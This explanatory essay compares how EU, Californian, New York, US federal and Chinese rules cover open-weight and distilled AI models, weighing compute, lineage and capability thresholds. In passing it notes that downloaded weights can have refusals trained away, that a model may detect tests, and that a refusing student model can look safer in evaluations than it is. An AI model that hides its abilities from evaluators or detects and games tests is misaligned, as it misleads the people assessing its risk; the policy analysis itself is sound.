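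Suppose the invented company behind Atlas and Pebble distils an open model, Pebble 3, from its proprietary Atlas 3. Training Pebble 3 took $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so the safety chapter applies. Atlas 3 has gone through the full process, and the company found its biological risk acceptable. Pebble 3 scores 58 on a test of biological knowledge, compared with 71 for Atlas 3, and it also scores lower on every other relevant test.

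Pebble 3 easily meets the benchmark condition, but it probably doesn't qualify. The company judged Atlas 3 acceptable partly because it filters answers and closes suspicious accounts. Anyone can download Pebble 3, train away its refusals and use it in private. Releasing the model this way creates a new way for it to cause harm and removes safeguards the company relied on when it judged Atlas 3. The company should bring in outside evaluators for biology.

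The company's case would be much stronger if Atlas 3 had passed without guardrails and after worst-case fine-tuning. Even then, the company should compare the two models with their refusals removed, because a student model that refuses to answer test questions can look safer than it is.

If Pebble 3 had taken only $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, the safety chapter wouldn't apply to it unless the Commission designated it, and the company wouldn't need the provision.

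### California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model".

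Before a developer deploys a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, it must publish a report on the model. If the developer and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, the report must summarise the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. "Deploy" includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying", so publishing the weights counts as deployment.

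An open copy of a frontier model is therefore covered. If Muse Spark 1.2 exceeded $10^{26}$ operations, so did Muse Spark Open, because they share a base. It is less clear whether they did. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per active weight per token. With 42 billion active weights, Muse Spark would have needed about 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold in pre-training alone, compared with the 14 trillion Google used to train the largest Gemma 3. Reinforcement learning also counts toward the threshold.

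California's definition doesn't mention distillation or the computation used to train the teacher model, so a model distilled from a frontier model is covered only if its own training exceeds the threshold. A student made by cutting down the teacher's network could be an exception, since a regulator might consider it a modification of the teacher.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally went further by also covering models made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model. According to a client alert on JD Supra, this meant using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar capabilities", at a computing cost above $5 million.

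The $5 million floor would have exempted many small models. One estimate puts the cost of computation for gpt-oss-120b at $4.2 million to $8.4 million, a range that includes the floor. The phrase "similar capabilities" would also have caused disputes about student models that match their teacher in mathematics but have far less factual knowledge.

The distillation clause lasted about three months. Hochul had signed the bill on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended law on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed the clause, a yearly outside audit, and a ban on deploying models that create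 an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The new definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is almost identical to California's. The statute doesn't cover a model just because it was distilled from a frontier model, though a New York agency can write further rules.

Both states also limit one version of the marginal-risk argument. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that is already public, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". So a company can't use this exclusion to dismiss a danger on the grounds that a rival's open model gives the same answers.

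### What a compute threshold misses

Suppose a company trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher model uses 400 billion parameters per token and took $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, a third of what training takes.

| Computation | Operations | Counts towards the student in California and New York? | Counts towards the student in the EU? |
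|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ | Yes | Yes |
| Running the teacher on the student's text | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ | Unclear | Probably |
| Training the teacher | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | Apparently not | Apparently not |

The EU's answer for the middle row is "probably" because the AI Act's recitals include "synthetic data generation" in training computation, and running a teacher to produce probabilities has much the same purpose. Including the teacher's computation brings the student's total to about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, which is above the EU's threshold; the student is otherwise well below it. In California and New York, the student is far below the threshold either way, even though its teacher is above it.

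The student model won't be as dangerous as the teacher in every way, since it can't store as many facts. But its compute total leaves out the computation that produced the reasoning it learned from the teacher.

Better training methods also weaken thresholds. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that once took $10^{26}$ operations would take $10^{25}$ after about two years. The law would then no longer cover new models with the same ability.

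How much this matters depends on the danger. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers who keep increasing their spending on computation with developers on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better methods and chips. The paper proves that on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the gap between the two eventually shrinks to zero. On measures without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the developers who keep increasing their spending may stay ahead indefinitely.

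Helping a novice make a known pathogen is closer to the limited kind of danger. Once a model can do it, further improvement adds little to the threat, and cheaper models will eventually be able to do it too. A fixed compute threshold is therefore a poor guide to this danger. It works better for long, complicated cyberattacks, if the most expensive models keep their lead there. The proof covers only the long run, so it doesn't show when a cheap model will reach a dangerous level.

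California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

### The federal debate over open weights

The US government can quickly cut off access to a hosted model, but no company can switch off weights it has already published. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

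The question then became whether Washington would restrict open releases. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published a letter defending open-weight AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign it (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). SiliconANGLE's headline described the letter as a warning against a ban (*Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter*, 2026). OpenAI and Google publish open models, so not signing doesn't show that they wanted a ban.

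On 4 August the White House gave AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release, which excludes American open-weight models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites people who spoke to US media, the framework covers only proprietary American models that show the most advanced hacking abilities on benchmarks, and companies submit them voluntarily. An open model could still face review later if its capabilities made a breakthrough.

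*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. According to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check its wording or the reasons for the exemption.

According to these accounts, the government could test Muse Spark 1.2 before its release as a paid service but would normally skip the nearly identical Muse Spark Open. If the aim is to catch mistakes while a company can still correct them, testing the open model before release matters more. The exemption is easier to defend if open models are reliably weaker than proprietary ones that the government has already tested. But a test of the proprietary version may leave out fine-tuning, which only the open version allows.

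Some members of Congress want firmer rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, would define risk mitigation as acceptable if it makes a frontier model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For an open model, that calculation would have to include everything people might later do with the weights.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight for frontier models: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and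 police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties.

Mascellino doesn't mention any provision in the accord specifically for open-weight releases. The accord's controls could apply to an open model during training, and an auditor could check the decision to publish it. But under the accord, companies should also monitor capabilities and alignment during deployment, and they can't monitor copies that other people run privately. This gap is significant because five of the six companies publish open weights. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and those standards could fill the gap.

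### China's export controls

China lists some AI technologies as restricted in an official export catalogue, and companies need a government licence to export them. Rules of this kind could treat open models differently from proprietary ones by exempting technology that is already public, for example through an open-source release.

The law would then treat two related models differently because the weights of one are already public, not because of their relationship or any measured difference in danger. Alibaba could leave an open Qwen model online, but might need a licence to install a Qwen Max model in a foreign data centre if the catalogue covered it.

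New open releases would be harder to handle, because the weights aren't public until they're uploaded. DeepSeek or Moonshot might therefore need a licence before uploading its next flagship model. A government that wanted to encourage open releases could make those licences easier to get.

### Should rules follow lineage or measured capability?

New York's repealed clause covered models based on their lineage, meaning the teacher model used to train them. A rule like this lets a developer plan an assessment early, because the developer knows before training starts which teacher it will use. The teacher's results also indicate which dangers to look for. And the rule doesn't depend on tests that a model may detect or that evaluators may run badly.

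But outsiders often can't establish lineage. Google hasn't named Gemma 4's teacher, and a company that disclosed less could avoid a duty that applied to a more open rival. Accidental ties are also common, and a broad rule might count the chatbot answers in DeepSeek's web data as distillation. A lineage rule would cover a harmless student of a dangerous teacher but miss an equally capable model with no known teacher, such as GLM-5.3.

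A rule based on measured capability treats equally dangerous models the same, whoever made them and whatever they cost to make. Capability is also closer to what the public needs protection from. Özcan and colleagues favour this approach, with developers releasing a model openly only when they have credible evidence that they can control its risks. But the result depends on the tools, token limits and fine-tuning that the testers use. The test also comes late, after the company has paid for the training and has a strong interest in a favourable result.

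When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are also useful for comparing definitions based on lineage, compute and capability. Lineage and compute both give developers good notice, but lineage is hard for outsiders to verify, and they usually have to estimate compute. Capability gives developers poor notice. Anyone can test an open model's capability once the weights are public, but by then it is too late to stop the release.

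A sensible law could use lineage and compute to decide who has to run tests, and the test results to decide who may publish. The old New York clause would have worked reasonably well as a trigger for testing if its cost floor had been lower. It would still have missed cheap models with no known teacher, so the law would also need a trigger based on capability, such as a high score on a short hacking or biology test. The White House reportedly already uses benchmark results to choose which proprietary models to test, and it could do the same for open models before their developers publish the weights.
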